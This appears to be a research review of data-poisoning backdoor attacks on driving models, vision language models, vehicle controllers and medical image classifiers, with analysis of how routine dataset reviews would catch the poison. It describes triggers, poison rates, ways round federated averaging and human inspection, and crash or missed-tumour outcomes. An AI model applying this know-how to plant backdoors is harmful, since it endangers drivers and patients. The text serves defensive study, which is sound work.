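Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to make vision language models for driving respond more slowly. They added faint reflections of objects such as bicycles to 10% of the training images in DriveLM, a dataset of driving questions, and put a long irrelevant passage before the correct answers, such as a promise of a funny story or an instruction to update the model. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 46% across two models and six kinds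 of reflection.

In a follow-up with one of the models, the success rate rose from below 3% at a 5% poison rate to between 61% and 71% at 20%. The published figures for the two passages are identical at three of the four poison rates tested but clearly different at the fourth. That may be a reporting error, so the apparent steep rise deserves little weight.

The harm is also uncertain. In one case, reflections lengthened the average answer from 177 words to 229, but the researchers did not measure how much later a car would brake. A car that waited for a 177-word answer before braking would already be dangerous, and one with a separate, faster braking system might not be affected. Reflections are also common on the road, and the backdoor sometimes responded to reflections of objects not used to train it. Ordinary driving might therefore set it off, and engineers might notice an answer that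 opens with a funny story.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined two triggers. An image generator added graffiti to walls in the camera images, and the question appeared in another language, such as Chinese instead of English. The model was meant to give the attacker's answer only when both were present. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 90% of the time and never activated without the trigger. It does not seem to need that much poison, since the average success rate over poison rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10% was also 90% for the larger of two versions of the model, DriveVLM.

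Poisoning improved some scores on clean questions, including one measure of word overlap with the reference answer, which rose by 5.5 points. A developer who checked only for a loss of quality would therefore miss the poisoning, although word overlap is a weak measure of whether the advice is safe.

The second trigger makes this attack hard to carry out from the roadside. An attacker can paint a wall, but someone or something inside the car must also ask the question in the right language. If the car's own software writes the questions, it will normally use the same language every time. The attack is more plausible in a car whose passengers can talk to the model. A carmaker that supports several languages could disrupt the attack by training the model on ordinary questions in those languages.

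The table compares the perception experiments. A range covers the different models, attacks and poison rates in the main tests.

| Task and trigger | Poisoned samples | What the attacker alters | Attack success | Effect on clean data | Trigger outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes, two cones | 20 to 100 (0.6% to 2.8%) | Image and label | Direction wrong by 16° to 26° | Almost none | Yes, two vehicles |
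| Lanes, mud or a cone | Mostly 10%: about 360 or 8,900 | Image and label | 65% to 97% | Accuracy down by up to 3 points | Photographs only, 57% |
| Lidar, object on a car roof | About 65 to 520 (2% to 14%) | Points and boxes | Just over 50% to 92% | Recall down by less than 10 points | Yes, 89% to 97% of frames |
| Segmentation, faint shape | Up to 2,000 (20%) | Image and pixel labels | 91% to 98% | Overlap score down by up to 10 points | No |
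| Driving questions, reflection | 10% | Image and answer | 0% to 46% | Little change reported | No |
| Driving questions, graffiti and language | 2.5% to 10% | Image, question and answer | 87% to 90% on average | Some scores rose | No |

### Poisoning the data that tunes the controller

Data poisoning can also target a car's controller, which turns a planned speed and path into braking, acceleration and steering. The controller has a few adjustable numbers that engineers often set using recorded drives. *BADControl*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in the controller by slightly altering those recordings. Because the attack targets control rather than perception, the car in the paper's cruise control test measured the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly but responded to it badly.

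The attack exploits the fact that a controller reacts more strongly to some rhythms than to others. Engineers describe the worst case by the peak gain:

peak gain = the largest value, over all frequencies, of (size of the car's response ÷ size of the disturbance)

The attacker looks for changes to the recordings that make this number as large as possible in a controller tuned on the altered data. The changes must stay below a set size and affect only part of the data, and the controller must remain stable. The car then drives normally until something disturbs it at the right frequency.

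In the cruise control scenario, the attacker drives ahead and alternately slows down and speeds up, in one example about every 11 seconds. An ordinary car behind the attacker copies these speed changes, and the backdoored car behind it amplifies them until it collides with the ordinary car, leaving the attacker's car undamaged.

Burbano and colleagues tested this backdoor attack in CARLA, a driving simulator, with two common types of controller. When the attacker accelerated at no more than 3 metres per second squared, the attack caused a crash in 33% of runs with one type and 78% with the other. At 3.5 to 5 metres per second squared, it caused a crash in every run. The same manoeuvres never caused a crash without the backdoor. In a lane-keeping test, evenly spaced patches on the road pushed the car up to 62% of its width into the next lane, while a car with a clean controller stayed in its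 lane.

The cruise control attack was repeated with small robots travelling at one metre per second. Half of the runs with the gentlest manoeuvre ended in a crash, as did all of the runs with the two stronger ones, though each manoeuvre was tried only a few times.

A program that searches for dangerous driving situations produced only one crash in total across 30 runs on each controller. At each step, it chose whatever brought the cars closest to a collision, whereas this attack requires the gap to widen first.

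Carmakers can defend controllers against backdoors better than they can defend perception systems. A controller is simple enough that engineers with a model of the car can calculate its peak gain, so they can look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Burbano and colleagues developed a tuning method that limits the peak gain for all small changes to the data, and it prevented the crashes in their simulations. But a company that carefully audits its images and labels may not think to apply the same controls to its driving logs.

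### From a wrong detection to a crash

A car normally has several chances to recover from a wrong detection, the first of which is tracking. The software follows objects over time, so it can keep another car in its model of the road even if the detector misses it for a moment. Suppose the lidar produces ten frames a second and the tracker drops an object after one second without a detection. If each frame failed independently, a backdoor that worked on 96% of frames, like the cargo bag, would hide a car for ten frames in a row about 66% of the time. The suitcase, which worked on 76% of frames, would do so only about 6% of the time.

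A backdoor's failures are probably not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike. A backdoor with a 76% success rate might work on every frame from one direction and on few from another, and then tracking would help much less. The published rates don't include the order of the failures, which matters as much as their number.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues started their measurements at 30 metres, but a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 55 metres to stop, even under hard braking. To cause a motorway crash, the backdoor would have to work from much further away, where fewer laser pulses reach the bag on the roof. A tracker that had already picked up the car at 80 metres would also predict that it was still there at 30. At 50 km/h, a car can stop in about 14 metres, so the test is more relevant to city streets.

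A bag on the roof that hides a car from lidar should not hide it from a camera or radar. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues name the use of several sensors as a defence, and suggest that an attacker could respond with a combined trigger, such as a bag with a coloured sticker for the camera. They tested neither idea. The protection also depends on how the vehicle combines its sensors. If each sensor has its own model, the attacker may have to poison several datasets. If one model processes all the sensor data together, a single poisoned dataset might train it to ignore the car with the bag, whatever the other sensors show.

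Maps mainly help against false lanes and missing signs. If a detailed map shows the road bending right, the car can reject detector output that contradicts it. Planning software can also reject a lane that suddenly swings by 20 degrees, although it might accept the smaller shifts that Liao and colleagues used. Driver-assistance systems without detailed maps are more vulnerable, but they normally have a driver who is supposed to be watching and might well brake or steer if the car began to leave the road. A driverless car lacks that protection but usually has more sensors and better maps.

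These safeguards work best when they don't share a weakness. An emergency braking system with its own radar could stop for a car that the main detector missed, but one that relies on the main detector would miss it too.

Among the perception experiments, only those by Han and colleagues went as far as a collision, and they didn't report a crash rate or test what a second sensor, a map or a driver would have changed. Burbano and colleagues reported crash rates for their controller experiment, but their backdoor acts after perception and planning, where most of these safeguards can't correct it. They also left out any system for detecting strange behaviour, which they suggest could partly protect the car. In their worked example, the car drove erratically for several seconds before crashing, which might have given an attentive driver time to brake.

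### Public datasets and company fleets

TuSimple has about 3,600 training images, as many as one camera taking ten pictures a second records in six minutes. A carmaker's dataset can be hundreds of times larger. If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of samples, then in a dataset of a million images, the attack that used 20 images with cones would need about 5,500, and the segmentation attack with a 5% poison rate would need 50,000.

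The driving experiments can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data, because none of them kept that number fixed while adding clean data. Comparing results on CULane and TuSimple doesn't help either, since the two datasets differ in difficulty as well as size.

A fleet also records more varied scenes than public datasets contain. Han and colleagues did not find their pair of cones in public datasets, but cars that drive past thousands of roadworks will occasionally record a standing cone next to a fallen one. Each correctly labelled example teaches the model that the cones don't matter, as the added frames of loaded cars did for lidar. Attackers could choose a rarer object, but they would have to make it, get it into the training data and later put it on the road without attracting attention.

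The researchers also edited their training files directly, so their changes did not have to get past the software that selects footage, a paid annotator who redraws the boxes or a reviewer who compares the label with the video. The closest any of them came to testing human review was the survey in which people looked for fake cars, and those people were not professional annotators.

A more informative experiment would put a fixed number of poisoned scenes into increasingly large driving datasets, have a normal annotation team label them, and run the trained model in a simulator with tracking, several sensors and a map. This would measure how often a poisoned scene leads to a crash rather than a wrong bounding box. None of these studies ran such an experiment, though it would not require a carmaker's own data or any risk on public roads.

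## What has been shown on medical imaging?

Researchers have planted backdoors in models that classify chest X-rays, brain MRI scans, CT scans and photographs of skin. In most of these experiments, the trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and in one, 47 poisoned images were enough. But the researchers used public datasets that they could edit freely. None of them kept the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones, so the claim that a few hundred poisoned scans would compromise a model trained on a million rests mostly on research into language models.

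### Experiments on X-rays, scans and photographs

In an early experiment, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. They added a trigger, a small black square, to 40% of the training images, possibly as many as 45,000, and labelled them all with one disease of the attacker's choice. With a square three pixels wide, the model reported that disease with at least 90% confidence in 67% to 99.8% of triggered images from patients who didn't have it, depending on the point in training. A model without the backdoor made the same mistake in up to 27% of images, so the trigger explains only part of the error rate.

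The backdoor barely changed the model's performance on clean images. When Nwadike and colleagues mixed triggered images into the test set, the overall score dropped clearly only once those images made up at least 10% of the set. A few triggered scans in a hospital's validation set would therefore probably go unnoticed. But the experiment used a poison rate of 40%, far more than any one supplier could normally achieve, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

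A later attack used much less poison. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) poisoned 47 of 4,708 chest X-rays (1%) by adding a bright square and changing the label. The attack succeeded 98.9% of the time on average over five runs, and clean accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% without poison. These are the lowest count and rate among the X-ray and scan experiments in which the attacker only poisoned the data. However, the images were only 28 pixels wide, so the three-by-three-pixel square covered about 1% of each image. Tamang also trained without random cropping and rotation, which developers often use and which might have weakened the trigger.

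In a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin, *Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing*, Coduri (2025) tested a more dangerous error, the missed tumour. The dataset held 5,712 brain MRI images, with three types of tumour and a "no tumour" class. Coduri added a white square to 571 images (10%) and labelled them all "no tumour", although 411 showed one. The square then made two networks miss 98.9% and 99.9% of tumours. Clean accuracy fell by 2 percentage points in one network and by 18 in the other, partly because of a poorly chosen learning rate, and a hospital would surely investigate the larger drop.

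When Coduri froze the pretrained layers and trained only the final classifier, the attack's success rate fell to 31% and 9%. But freezing the layers lowered the first network's accuracy from 99% to 81% even before any poisoning, so few hospitals would want this defence.

A trigger can also be something already in the images. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks in Medical Image*, found 335 photographs of skin lesions in which doctors had drawn on the skin with a pen. They labelled all 335 malignant, including 294 that showed benign lesions. The trained model classified 96% of pen-marked test photographs as malignant.

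The researchers concluded that poisoning "as little as 10%" of the data is enough, but they took this rate from earlier papers and tested no lower one. The 10% is also a share of one class. The malignant and benign classes held 3,350 photographs each, so the pen-marked photographs made up 5% of the whole dataset. Only 70% of the dataset was used for training, so the training set contained about 235 pen-marked photographs, roughly 206 of them with false labels.

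This experiment is especially relevant to curated pipelines because the attacker changed only labels, as an annotation supplier could. But Nikulins and colleagues relabelled every pen-marked photograph they found. An annotator who handled a tenth of them would leave the rest correctly labelled, mostly as benign, so the training data would give the model little basis for associating pen marks with cancer.

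Nikulins and colleagues also poisoned brain MRI slices so that a network would classify a healthy brain as having a tumour. In one version, they raised every black background pixel by a single brightness level, which nobody would see on a screen. This worked every time on three kinds of network. However, developers often rescale the brightness of scans before training, which can erase this trigger. A second version slightly distorted the whole image and succeeded 96% of the time.

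An attacker could even add the trigger before there is an image to look at. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through the body from many directions, and software then reconstructs a picture from these measurements. In work presented at the MICCAI conference in 2024, Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, added a trigger to the measurements:

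altered measurements = original measurements + α × trigger pattern

The pattern is designed to affect the diagnosis strongly while changing the reconstructed picture as little as possible. In a test on CT scans of COVID-19 patients and healthy people, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time, and the pictures looked normal. Accuracy on clean scans was 99.2%, compared with 99.8% without a backdoor. The success rate was still 98% when the strength α was reduced to three tenths of its original value, but fell to 2.7% at one tenth. This matches the theory of Seddik and Seddik, in which weakening a trigger has little effect while it is strong but quickly defeats the attack once it is weak.

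The CT experiment has two main weaknesses. Yang and colleagues don't report how many scans they poisoned, so the experiment doesn't show how many an attack needs. They also split the data at random by image, and the images came from only 160 people. Slices from the same person probably ended up in both the training and test sets, which would make the task easier than diagnosing new patients.

*Poisoned Lung* (2026), a student thesis from Aalborg University, compared three triggers on the public ChestX-ray14 dataset: a patch of pixels, a smooth warping of the image and a change to its spatial frequencies. All three could produce a backdoor while overall performance stayed high. A defence that shrinks each image and pads its edges stopped some but not all of the attacks. The BAPLe attack on pretrained medical models needed only a handful of poisoned images, but the attacker also ran the training.

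| Images | Trigger | Poisoned samples | Attack success | Effect on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112,120 chest X-rays | Black square | 40% | 67% to 99.8% during training | Almost none |
| 4,708 small chest X-rays | Bright square | 47 (1%) | 98.9% | Almost none |
| 5,712 brain MRI images | White square | 571 (10%) | 98.9% and 99.9% | Accuracy down by 2 and 18 points |
| Brain MRI slices | Brighter background, or distortion | 10% | 100% and 96% | No unpoisoned model for comparison |
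| 6,700 skin photographs | Pen marks | About 235 in training (5%) | 96% | No unpoisoned model for comparison |
| CT scans of 160 people | Pattern in the scanner's measurements | Not reported | 98.4% | Accuracy down by 0.6 points |

### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim about data poisoning in medical AI in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. They argue that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system whatever the size of its training set. They reviewed 41 earlier studies and used them to construct eight attack scenarios, but ran no experiments of their own.

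Their figures for imaging have weak support. They report that attacks using 100 to 500 poisoned images succeed 70% to 95% of the time against convolutional networks (the standard type in the experiments above) trained on 10,000 to a million images. Their main reference is a 2019 version of *BadNets*, which tested attacks on handwritten digits and road signs. They cite the same paper for the claim that an attack needs about 200 to 400 poisoned images whether the network trains on 10,000 images or a million, but *BadNets* made no such comparison. For vision transformers, a newer type of network, they cite a paper from 2018, two years before researchers introduced that type. The main table gives these references for its imaging figures, and an appendix lists others.

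The idea that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data comes largely from Souly and colleagues' work on language models. In a 2025 preprint of the same paper, Abtahi and colleagues attributed it to research published that October on poisoned documents. They also note that a model sees each poisoned image several times during training, but the clean images repeat just as often.

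The range of 100 to 500 is still plausible for small datasets. Tamang needed no more than 47 poisoned images, and the pen-mark experiment used about 235. But both training sets had fewer than 5,000 images, so these counts were 1% and 5% of the data. The results could therefore reflect either a minimum number of poisoned images or a minimum poison rate.

In the best-known of the scenarios, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and a pneumonia detector then starts to miss the disease in patients from a particular demographic group. Abtahi and colleagues state that this is hypothetical. Nobody has run the experiment on anything close to a million medical images.

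In this scenario, 250 poisoned images would probably also be too few to make the model fail on a whole group of patients. Suppose that 100,000 of the million images come from the targeted group, and that 10,000 of those show pneumonia and have correct labels. If the attacker adds 250 more that show pneumonia but have the label "healthy", only about 2.4% of the labels on the group's pneumonia images are false, and the model would mostly learn the correct answer. A trigger such as a white square is different because clean images almost never contain it, so nearly all the images with the trigger have the attacker's label. The language-model result applies to triggers of that kind. To target the whole group, an attacker would probably need thousands of false labels, or a second, rarer trigger.

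Abtahi and colleagues make a stronger case about who could insert the images. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators all add to medical datasets as part of their normal work. The survey by Grosse and colleagues left this group out. These workers don't have to break into anything or know how the developer trains the model, and a hospital that builds its own software is equally exposed. But few of these workers control everything an attacker needs. A technician can affect the image, but the label usually comes from a radiologist's report or from the developer's own readers.

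One of their calculations also shows that the poison rate a reviewer would find depends on whether they check the combined dataset or a single hospital's contribution. If one of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 images and 250 of them are poisoned, the rate in the combined dataset is 0.025%, which they describe as invisible to statistical checks. The rate in that hospital's contribution is 1.25%, or one image in 80.

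Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months to discover a poisoned model, and possibly years. These figures are expert judgement, since there are no known cases to measure, but the reasoning is sensible. If software misses more cancers in one group of patients, the hospital may attribute this to existing inequalities in health care, and the harm may become clear only when the cancers reach a later stage. Privacy law also makes hospitals reluctant to compare identifiable patient records with one another, although Abtahi and colleagues regard this as a practical obstacle rather than an absolute legal barrier. A backdoor with a rare trigger might take even longer to discover because it would harm so few patients.

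### Medical misinformation from the open web

In a better-known experiment on text, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a language model's training data with medical misinformation (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). The resulting model produced significantly more harmful medical content but still did well on the usual benchmarks.

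This doesn't show that 0.001% would be enough for scans, because 0.001% of a 100-billion-token training set is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, while 0.001% of 100,000 scans is one scan. The attack also had no trigger and aimed to make the model repeat false medical claims in general, so the results can't be compared directly with the success rate of a backdoor.

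The largest difference is how the data reaches the developer. The researchers simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that includes a lot of web material. NYU Langone Health, in a summary of the study, attributes the vulnerability to unverified data scraped from the internet. Anyone can publish a web page that a developer might collect, but a stranger can't normally add an X-ray to a hospital's archive. Even in The Pile, according to the study's supplement, most mentions of medical concepts came from PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers and abstracts where publishing is harder than putting up a web page, though not impossible.

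Abtahi and colleagues describe one way outsiders might get text into a curated medical dataset. In this scenario, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. Software that transcribes the consultations puts the stories into patient records, and a later model trains on them. The estimated cost is $20,000 to $200,000. Abtahi and colleagues give this scenario a low confidence rating and know of no precedent. The attack would also work much less well for imaging, because patients can't easily fake a nodule on a CT scan.

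### Federated training

Hospitals often can't pool their scans because of privacy rules. In federated training, each hospital keeps its scans, trains a copy of the model on them and sends back only the updated parameters. A central server combines the copies, sends the result to all the hospitals and starts another round. The simplest method takes an average, weighted by the number of images at each hospital:

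new shared model = Σ (n_k ÷ n) × model from hospital k

Here n_k is the number of images at hospital k, and n is the total. The project's organisers never see the scans or labels, so they can't check for a white square or get a second radiologist to read a sample. They can look for unusual parameters, but honest hospitals' parameters can also look unusual because their patients and scanners differ. Some projects also hide each hospital's updates from the server to protect patients' privacy.

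In return, averaging dilutes the influence of a single dishonest hospital. Coduri simulated four hospitals with about 1,140 training images each and let one or more of them poison their own data. The table shows how often the trigger made the shared model miss a tumour.

| Dishonest hospitals | Poisoned images in total | Success against VGG-16 | Success against MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 342 | 34% | 59% |
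| One | 684 | 44% | 69% |
| One | 1,026 | 29% | 41% |
| Two | 685 | 99% | 93% |

The second and fourth rows have almost the same number of poisoned images, but the attack worked much better when the images were split between two hospitals. So in federated training, the number of poisoned images isn't enough to predict whether a backdoor will work. Adding more poison at one hospital eventually weakened the attack, perhaps because that hospital's model then conflicted more with the others. When the simulated hospitals had different mixes of patients, one dishonest hospital succeeded less than 20% of the time against VGG-16.

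When the same networks trained on all the images in one place, 571 poisoned images gave a success rate of about 99%. Federated training therefore seems to make an attack by a single hospital harder, although Coduri used different learning rates in the two settings, which may explain part of the difference. In a real project with 20 to 50 hospitals, each hospital would have less influence than one of only four.

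But the dishonest hospitals in this experiment only altered their images. A hospital that controls its own training can also change the parameters before sending them, for example by exaggerating its update to counteract the averaging. The server could reject unusually large updates, but Abtahi and colleagues cite studies in which attackers got past such checks by keeping their updates within the normal range.

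*Secure yet fragile*, a 2026 journal study of federated medical models, found higher success rates. With plain averaging, attacks by compromised hospitals succeeded up to 99.9% of the time on images of bowel tissue and 100% on images of kidney cells. Keeping part of the model private to each hospital reduced the success rate to zero on CT images of organs, but left the model highly vulnerable on the kidney cells. The choice of method and dataset can matter as much as the number of dishonest participants, so a consortium would have to test its own set-up.

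### Getting the trigger into a patient's scan

Most of the triggers in these experiments exist only in image files, so an attacker would have to edit the scan after the scanner produces it and before the software analyses it. Anyone who can do that could also paint over the tumour, but with a backdoor the edit can be much smaller and the same for every patient.

The trigger must also remain in the image after any preprocessing. Coduri placed the white square on the head rather than on the black background. A square in a black corner could be lost if the software crops each image to the head, and an outsider might not know about such steps.

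Yang and colleagues consider their attack easier because the attacker needs access only to the scanner or its connection, not to the protected diagnostic model. That is enough when using the trigger, but beforehand the attacker must also get altered scans into the training data and calculate the trigger using a model that already performs the task. Hospitals usually send developers finished images rather than raw measurements, so the attacker would probably need to control a scanner at a contributing hospital, and later another wherever the target patient is scanned.

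Radiographers put a small metal letter, L or R, beside the patient to show which side of the body is which, and it appears on the X-ray. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches in Classification* describes earlier work in which models for detecting COVID-19 relied on these side markers, and on annotations and image borders, instead of signs of disease in the lungs. No attacker was involved, but the result shows that models readily learn from such marks. An attacker could therefore use an unusual style of marker as a trigger and get it into a scan without hacking anything, by placing it next to the patient.

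The mark has to be rare, however, because a standard letter appears on many correctly labelled X-rays, which would weaken the backdoor in training and expose it in validation. If a hospital's own marker became a trigger, its staff would probably notice that the software performed badly on all their patients, but they might have trouble telling whether it was deliberate.

Patients could deliver some triggers themselves, for example by drawing on their skin before having a mole photographed. Nikulins and colleagues suggest that people might use backdoors to obtain false diagnoses and deceive insurers. Nwadike and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud accounts for 3% to 15% of US health spending, and also mention companies that want approval for a drug or device. These motives are more believable than a plot to harm a stranger, because the person who benefits can control the trigger. But an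 insurer paying for cancer treatment would normally also want a biopsy result, which a pen mark would not change.

Another form of extortion needs no trigger. At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno described an attacker who corrupts a small share of a hospital's data and then offers to sell the hospital a list of the corrupted files, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*. This would be easier than planting a backdoor because it doesn't depend on what a model learns. The hospital could make its own list by comparing its files with backups, unless the corruption began before the oldest backup.

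### What a radiologist would catch

A driver may have a second to react when a car makes a mistake, but a radiologist can usually look at the scan for as long as necessary. If the radiologist reads it independently, a tumour goes unnoticed only when both the software and the radiologist miss it:

P(tumour missed) = P(software misses it) × P(radiologist misses it, given no alert)

Suppose the trigger makes the software miss a tumour 99% of the time, and a careful radiologist would miss it 10% of the time. The chance that both miss it is about 10%, roughly the same as without the software. If the radiologist trusts the software and looks less carefully when it finds nothing, the radiologist's miss rate might rise to 40%, and the chance that both miss the tumour would also rise to about 40%. None of the imaging experiments included a radiologist, so the size of this effect for a backdoored model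 is unknown.

The protection also depends on what the software does. Some programs mark suspicious areas for a radiologist who reads every scan. Others sort the reading queue, and a backdoor could delay an urgent case by hours even if the radiologist eventually reads it correctly. A program that clears scans as normal without a human reading them would remove this protection.

False alarms are easier to catch than missed tumours. The attacks by Nikulins and colleagues made healthy brains and benign moles look diseased to the model. A radiologist would see that the highlighted brain contains no tumour, or a doctor would order another test. The patient might be anxious and have an unnecessary biopsy, but probably wouldn't be treated for cancer.

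Radiologists are less likely to recognise the attack itself. They could see a white square if they looked for it, but might take it for a fault in the image. A pen mark looks normal, and a slightly brighter background is invisible.

Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the model, could help reveal a trigger. Nwadike and colleagues found that the highlighted area moved from the lungs to the black square when the trigger was present, and Coduri found the same with brain scans. But both studies placed their triggers where a heat map would look odd, and Nwadike and colleagues did not test one in an area that a radiologist would expect the model to use. Nikulins and colleagues tried three heat-map methods on the brighter background, and only one exposed the trigger, while the other two highlighted other parts of the image. Radiologists also have little reason to open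 a heat map for a scan in which the software found nothing.

Radiologists' corrections can weaken the backdoor if the developer adds the corrected scans to the next training set, because the model then trains on examples of the trigger with the right label. This works only if the radiologist notices the tumour and reports the error, and both become less likely as people come to rely on the software. AuntMinnieEurope also warns that staff may lose the skill to read scans themselves if they practise less. Cuocolo adds that a hospital can't patch a poisoned model like ordinary software, because someone must retrain it from scratch and validate it again, which costs roughly ten times more.

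Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models, including older versions and products from other companies, and asking radiologists to review the scans on which they disagree. An attacker who had poisoned one supplier's data would then have to fool the other models too. The proposal is untested, and Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many extra reviews it would require. They note that expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If the models disagreed equally often, a hospital with 10,000 scans would have 300 to 500 to review, and a backdoor that affected one patient would add one more. The radiologist would have a good chance of finding that patient's tumour on a second look, but little reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the training data.

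## Would routine quality checks notice the poison?

Routine quality checks would probably remove some of the poison from a curated dataset, but often not enough to prevent a backdoor, and the people doing them might not realise there had been an attack. Developers use these checks to find honest mistakes. They work best on labels that look wrong and worst on altered images whose labels look right.

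| Check | Poison it can reveal | Poison it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a random sample | Wrong labels and visible triggers | Most of a few hundred poisoned samples in a large dataset |
| Agreement between annotators | Wrong labels from one dishonest annotator | Altered images, and labels changed after the annotators finish |
| Consensus reading by specialists | False diagnoses and outlines | Faint triggers on correctly labelled scans |
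| Format and duplicate checks | Damaged files, and edited copies of images already in the dataset | Originals that the attacker altered and saved in the right format |
| Accuracy on a held-out set | Poison that lowers accuracy in general | Most backdoors |

Checking for duplicates can catch one crude kind of attack. The researchers who put stickers on stop signs pasted the stickers onto copies of training images. If the originals are also in the dataset, each poisoned image has a near-duplicate with a different label, and software can list such pairs. An attacker who alters the originals instead leaves no such pairs. Duplicates alone are also too common to be suspicious. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023) estimates that 14.8% of the images in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs, are near-duplicates.

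### The chance of finding poison in a random sample

Suppose a training set of N samples contains k poisoned ones, and a reviewer looks at n samples picked at random. Let r be the chance that the reviewer recognises a poisoned sample when looking at it. Each pick then has a chance of rk/N of exposing the poison, so the chance of finding at least one poisoned sample is:

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − rk/N)^n

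If 250 samples in a million are poisoned, a reviewer who recognises every poisoned sample has a 22% chance of finding at least one by checking 1,000 samples. Checking 10,000 raises the chance to 92%. If the reviewer recognises only one poisoned sample in ten, the chance of finding one among those 10,000 falls to 22%.

| Poisoned samples | Samples reviewed | Chance of finding any, r = 1 | Chance of finding any, r = 0.1 | Average number found, r = 1 |
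|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 in 1 million | 1,000 | 22% | 2% | 0.25 |
| 250 in 1 million | 10,000 | 92% | 22% | 2.5 |
| 250 in 1 million | 100,000 | Almost 100% | 92% | 25 |
| 20 in 5,000 | 100 | 33% | 4% | 0.4 |
| 20 in 5,000 | 500 | 87% | 18% | 2 |

Medical developers have an advantage here because their datasets are small. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, two pathologists reviewed 1,555 randomly chosen training images of cancer tissue. If one image in 1,000 had been poisoned, a sample of that size would have had a 79% chance of including at least one. A company with 5,000 scans can have specialists read all of them, and detection then depends only on r.

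The formula applies when the reviewer picks each sample separately, but driving data comes as video, which is more convenient to review in whole clips. Suppose the million images form 20,000 clips of 50 frames, and the 250 poisoned frames fill five of those clips. Reviewing 200 clips still covers 10,000 frames, but the chance of finding a poisoned one drops from 92% to about 5%. A developer should therefore review a few frames from many clips.

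### How well people recognise poisoned images

The value of r depends mainly on whether the label is wrong. In the most thorough experiment, *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies. They used 16 attacks to make 16 datasets of tiny CIFAR-10 images. Each dataset had 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. Three people inspected each dataset and judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

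The inspectors caught 92% of the poison when the attack changed only the labels, and 89% when it changed both image and label, as in most of the driving and medical experiments. When it changed only the image, they caught less than 14%, which is little better than guessing. They also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images. At these rates, a review of 10,000 images from the million would flag about 900 clean images and only two with both a wrong label and a trigger.

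Real reviewers might do better or worse than the inspectors. Scans and street scenes are much sharper than CIFAR-10 pictures, but they contain more to look at. The inspectors knew they were looking for tampering, and one image in ten contained it. A reviewer who is checking the edges of bounding boxes, and sees one poisoned image in 4,000, would probably be less alert.

Subtle triggers are hard to see even for people who know about them. *WaNet* (2021) introduced a trigger that slightly warps the whole image. The researchers explained the attack to 40 people and showed them 25 traffic-sign images along with warped versions of them. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones. Across both kinds of image, they were wrong 28% of the time, compared with at most about 7% for earlier triggers.

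In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make synthetic training images with the trigger built in. They argue that triggers are harder to identify in generated images than in photographs because generated images always contain some flaws. Developers who add synthetic images to a small dataset therefore probably shouldn't rely on people to check them for triggers.

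A low poison rate makes it easier to assemble the verified clean set that many defences need. Zeng and colleagues found that a single poisoned image in a set of 100 was enough to ruin one detector, but 1,000 images drawn at random from the million have a 78% chance of containing no poison. If reviewers then remove 89% of any poison in the sample, the chance rises to about 97%. If the poison is clean-label, reviewers remove less of it, and the chance rises only to about 81%.

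### Removing the rest

A review of 10,000 images that finds and deletes two poisoned ones leaves the other 248 in the training set. In the language-model experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor and 100 did not. Nobody has established such a threshold for images, but if the same numbers applied, reviewers would have to remove more than 60% of the poisoned images to get below 100. Even if they recognised every poisoned image they saw, they would have to look at more than 600,000 of the million images.

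Reviewers who caught 89% would have to look at about 670,000 images. If they looked at all one million, about 27 poisoned images would remain, which is more than the 20 well-chosen ones that were enough in one CIFAR-10 experiment. With clean-label poison, a complete review might leave about 215 poisoned images.

Tracing a poisoned image to its source can help the developer find and remove the rest. In the example from Abtahi and colleagues, one of 50 hospitals supplied 20,000 of the million images, including all 250 poisoned ones. Once a reviewer finds one, the developer can inspect another 1,000 images from that hospital and expect to find 12 or 13 more. It can then set aside everything the hospital supplied, which removes all the poison and only 2% of the data. If an annotator planted the poisoned labels, the developer can do the same with that person's work. To do either, the developer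 needs records of who supplied and labelled each image.

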